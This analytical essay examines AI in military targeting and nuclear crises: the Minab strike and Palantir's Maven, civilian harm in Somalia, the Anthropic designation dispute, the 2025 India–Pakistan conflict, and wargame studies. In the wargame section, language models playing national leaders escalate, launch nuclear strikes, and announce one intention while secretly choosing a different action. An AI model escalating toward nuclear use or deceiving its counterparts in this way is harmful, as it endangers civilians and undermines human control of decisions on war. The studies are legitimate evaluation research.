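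AI's share of the blame is therefore in dispute. Anonymous officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo, and Semafor's sources blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, has said that a human made the final decision. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among several failures. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may have amplified bad intelligence that it did not create.

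That last view fits the evidence best. The false entry was years old and could have caused the same strike in a slower war. But the pace that Maven made possible also took away the time someone might have used to recheck it. A brief check would have been enough, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Semafor, citing Reuters. Petraeus's point is true but limited, because a person who approves a target based on a wrong record isn't much of a check on that record.

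Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Central Command has since used AI to verify intelligence too. The update shows that such a check was technically possible within months of the strike, and Erfan treats it as proof of the gap that investigators described. It is not an admission of fault, since a careful company would add such a check after an accident whoever was to blame.

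Davis's warnings about outdated data and unconnected systems closely match what happened at Minab. His warning about opaque software does not apply, because anyone who opened the entry could have read it and compared it with a photograph. He also warned about AI systems misreading each other, but the published accounts do not describe this. His warning about a crowded chain of people applies only in part. Several agencies handled the information, and each may have assumed that another had checked it, but most of the people whose job was to ask about civilians were gone.

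### What an error rate means at this pace

Suppose that a force strikes N targets, that a share e of the proposed targets is wrong, and that human reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then:

Wrong targets struck = N × e × (1 − c)

Davis's 90% success rate implies a 10% error rate. At 1,000 targets a day with no effective review, that would mean 100 wrong targets a day, and a 1% error rate would mean 10. Over 13,000 targets, the totals would be 1,300 and 130. Both error rates are hypothetical, and the Pentagon has published no rate of wrong strikes for Maven.

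If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, the 100 wrong targets fall to 10. But review takes time, and 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners can check fixed sites long before a war, and where they have done so, reviewers are under less pressure than the pace of strikes suggests.

More review time would not have been enough at Minab. A reviewer who checks an outdated entry against the database it came from will confirm it, however long the review takes, so c is close to zero for that kind of error. Better image recognition would help only if someone used it to examine the site and compared the result with the database entry.

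The formula also shows why a more accurate system can do more total harm. If AI halved a force's error rate but let it strike three times as many targets, the force would hit 50% more wrong targets. Claims that AI makes targeting more precise are usually about the error rate, but the total number of errors also matters to people living near the targets.

### Evidence from Somalia

In Airwars' November 2026 study, Shabibi examined what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven was introduced. The US military brought the software to the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of local drone footage. By then, US forces had been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

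The study can't show that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes the software aided, so outsiders can't compare them with other strikes. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and US forces were striking more often. Either change could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the system's record there may not show how it performs under tighter rules.

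The finding is some evidence against the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer, because an improvement large enough to matter might have shown up in the figures. A fair test would need a list of the strikes that Maven supported, but the military has identified only a few. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets of strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes.

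### Dependence on private companies

Davis thought the US government had little choice but to rely on private companies for AI, and that this could become a strategic problem if it kept the military from the best people and technology. One of his examples was Google, which accommodated Chinese censorship while expressing opposition to work on Maven. Google's departure did little lasting damage because Palantir took its place. But the integration Davis wanted has since deepened the dependence that worried him. Palantir would now be harder to replace, because more than 100,000 people use its software and it has replaced the older systems that might have served as a fallback.

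Palantir has not tried to restrict what the military does with Maven. Louis Mosley, who heads its British and European business, told the BBC in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline that its military customers are responsible for how they use the technology. Anthropic, by contrast, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the Pentagon had never before given to an American company, according to Gizmodo.

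Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

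Davis expected trouble from companies that refused to work with the government. Anthropic was willing to do so on conditions, and the military used Claude during the war. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that private companies should not have to guard against the misuse of military AI, and that punishing one for trying is a warning sign. The argument is persuasive about who should set the limits, but it doesn't address what a company should do when the government sets none.

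The appeals court's reasoning raises a concern that Davis did not discuss, that a supplier can alter a system after the military has come to rely on it. This concern applies not only to Anthropic but also to Palantir, which changed Maven after Minab. Few people would object to that change, but the government also depends on Palantir for future changes.

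## Escalation in real and simulated crises

Iran could not respond to the 2026 bombing with nuclear weapons. Davis worried more about regional wars in which the losing side could use them. He thought AI might turn such a war nuclear even if nobody attempted a disarming strike. It could happen through rushed decisions, fabricated media, a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or the desperation of the side with worse technology.

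### Speed and diplomacy

Davis uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate the danger of haste. On 19 October 1962, three days into the crisis, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, told President Kennedy that he saw no solution "except direct military action right now." Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. Davis thinks faster decisions might have led to a different outcome.

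The Cuban example is stronger than Davis makes it. Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about. Software that processed the same intelligence faster would also have missed them, so it would only have made LeMay's advice look safer than it was.

Davis adds that battlefield AI, as conceived in 2019, would not include live reporting on diplomacy. It could therefore recommend a strike just as negotiators were about to reach a deal. Adding diplomatic reports would only partly solve this, because some diplomacy is secret. The 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis included a promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy shared with only a few advisers, so nobody would have entered it into a targeting system.

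Faster preparation can also give leaders more time to negotiate, a possibility Davis does not discuss. Suppose an enemy attack is 24 hours away and a defence takes ten hours to prepare. Leaders can negotiate for 14 hours before they have to order the preparations. If AI cuts the preparation time to two hours, they have 22. But if AI also lets the enemy attack within six hours, they have only four. The time available therefore depends partly on the enemy's technology, which a government does not control.

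### Regional deterrence

Davis's optimism about regional deterrence rests on preventing wars. AI that can defeat anti-access/area-denial (A2/AD) defenses makes the American promise to defend allies more believable, so a war that could turn nuclear is less likely to start.

His fear concerns how wars end, since a losing Russia or China might "escalate to de-escalate", which means using a few nuclear weapons to frighten the other side into stopping. The two halves of his argument fit together in a simple product:

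Chance of nuclear war = chance of a regional war × chance that such a war turns nuclear

If, for illustration, the chance of war is 10% and the chance that a war turns nuclear is also 10%, the chance of nuclear war is 1%. If AI halves the chance of war to 5% but triples the chance that it turns nuclear to 30%, the chance of nuclear war rises to 1.5%. So Davis's optimism is justified only if AI reduces the chance of war by a larger factor than it raises the chance that a war turns nuclear. He estimates neither, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Washington has some influence over whether a war turns nuclear, because it can limit its war aims and leave a losing opponent a way out.

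### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days in May 2025. Davis edited a 2014 book on an earlier standoff between them.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft. Both sides then used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier fighting. India counted 300 to 400 Pakistani drones in one night. It attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harops, drones that circle over an area and dive onto targets such as radars.

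On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day. Its army said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. That afternoon senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to stop firing. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, while India maintains that it dealt with Pakistan directly.

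The documented use of AI was modest. Indian officers later said the army had used it to combine intelligence, rank threats and forecast the weather for long-range fire. The government describes Akashteer, the network that coordinated India's air defences, as AI-enabled. These are the users' own accounts, and they do not show that AI changed the pace of the fighting.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. A fast missile and a short distance were enough to create this deadline, the shortest of the conflict. Political decisions were much slower, and India waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before it struck. Diplomacy failed during that wait but succeeded within four days of fighting, so it can still work in a fast war. But by then, missiles had already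 landed near a nuclear headquarters. Neither army was close to collapse, so the conflict was not a test of Davis's warning about a humiliated loser.

It did test his warning about fabricated media. Someone used AI to alter footage of an earlier press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The video drew roughly 700,000 views on X before users attached a correction, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. In another fake, President Trump appeared to threaten to wipe out Pakistan. Much of the false material did not involve AI. People passed off old footage and video game clips as scenes from the fighting, and Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that never took place.

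These cases show that false media spread, but view counts are not evidence that anyone with authority believed a video or acted on it. The clearest sign that a fake reached a leader came five days after the ceasefire, when Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper had called his country's air force the king of the skies. The front page he relied on was fake, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out. Dar used it to boast, and no military decision depended on it. The main decisions of the conflict can be explained more simply as responses to real events, the killings at Pahalgam and the missile strikes.

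Public anger did make peace politically harder. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, users abused him online until he restricted access to his account. Davis had this kind of pressure in mind, but both governments stopped fighting despite it.

### Language models as leaders

Nuclear crises are rare, so researchers also study simulated ones. Davis described AI in wargames as software that helped people vary a game and analyse the results. Since then, researchers have used language models to play the leaders.

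In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interact for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The prompts did not mention that this was a simulation. The researchers tested five models in three situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

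None of the models reduced tensions to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral situation, but its nations took so many actions that this came to 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation on average. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched nuclear attacks about 7% of the time, in one case with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it."

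Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. The simulated nations had simplified histories and goals that often conflicted, and every action took effect immediately. The researchers suspect that the models picked up a bias from the academic literature, where there is more analysis of how states escalate than of how they de-escalate, but they did not test this.

Two years later, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

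At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, so threats seldom worked. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The game's rules partly explain this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could still win. Making concessions under these rules mostly meant losing, so it is less surprising than Payne suggests that no player made any.

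The game also replaced some actions at random with more extreme ones, to simulate accidents. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Payne acknowledges this, but still counts both as GPT-5.2's nuclear wars in his table. The 95% figure may also include games that qualified because of an accident rather than a player's choice.

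Deadlines had the most striking effect. In six games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons once and lost every game, against both rivals. In eight games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six. This resembles Davis's worry about speed, but the deadlines did not leave GPT-5.2 short of time to think. They gave the game a known end, and a player losing on the last turn has nothing left to protect, while a real government would still have to live with the aftermath. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

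His results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, according to Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). A similar test in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, produced less escalation. Two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the testers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own aims in both runs, so the escalation in other studies may depend a good deal on the aims researchers assign.

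Small changes in wording can also change how often a model launches. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power in a game, on the last turn, when a launch guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. In one version the country was already sure to win. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 of its English runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its English runs but never in Japanese. Sonnet's rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, though the instruction had nothing to do with strategy.

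The largest study gives a much lower rate of nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, which had nothing to win. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the countries' real doctrines.

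The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne's figure is a share of games and Jensen and colleagues' is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. Reaching 95% would require a chance of about 9% per decision. Decisions within a game are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that an adviser who recommends restraint 98% of the time would still be unsafe in a long crisis.

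None of these experiments shows what a government would do, because real leaders have advisers, allies and families, and may be afraid. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That comparison is closer to what officials need to know, but it also comes from a game.

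In October 2019, Davis qualified his reassurance by saying that AI in wargames could lead to bad decisions. The experiments show how that could happen. A planner who read only that nuclear threats failed three times out of four might conclude that threats are useless and only force works, without realizing that the rules had rewarded escalation from the start. There is no public evidence that any government has drawn this conclusion.

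The experiments also support Davis's view that decisions on war cannot be left to software. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would never notice this inconsistency. Asking five times takes little effort and would expose it, but would not show which answer was right.

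Forecasting has a similar weakness. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes how AI models assessed the Iran war during the conflict. The models correctly rated the use of a nuclear weapon as highly unlikely. But Gemini 3.1 Flash overestimated the chance that Iran would formally leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that the diplomatic consequences would deter it. Being right about nuclear use proves little, because a forecast of "no nuclear use" in every crisis since 1945 would always have been correct, yet would give no warning of the first exception.

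### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A government that loses its early-warning systems in a crisis may think a nuclear attack is coming and that it will soon be unable to order a reply. Davis cites James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, who argued in 2018 that the danger is greater where the same radars, satellites and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack on these systems meant to win a conventional battle can then look like preparation for a nuclear attack. Spying adds to the confusion because the victim may not know whether an intruder came to read messages or to block them.

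AI can help an attacker map a network and find its weak points. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, mostly by improving existing techniques. Davis notes that defenders can also use AI to search military systems for signs of an intrusion.

No AI-assisted attack on NC3 is publicly known, but a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system would have strong reason to keep it secret. A general rise in cyberattacks would also be weak evidence of how exposed military command networks are, because they are usually better protected than ordinary ones.

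The closest public cases involve drones and missiles. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and a year later India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. But both could see what had been hit and that the damage was limited. The victim of a cyberattack may not know how far the intruder has gotten into the system, and that uncertainty would create the pressure Davis describes.

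### Human control

Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except North Korea and Israel, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments cover the final decision but still allow AI to shape the warnings and options that leaders see. An official with 45 seconds to judge an incoming missile would have to rely almost entirely on the warning system.
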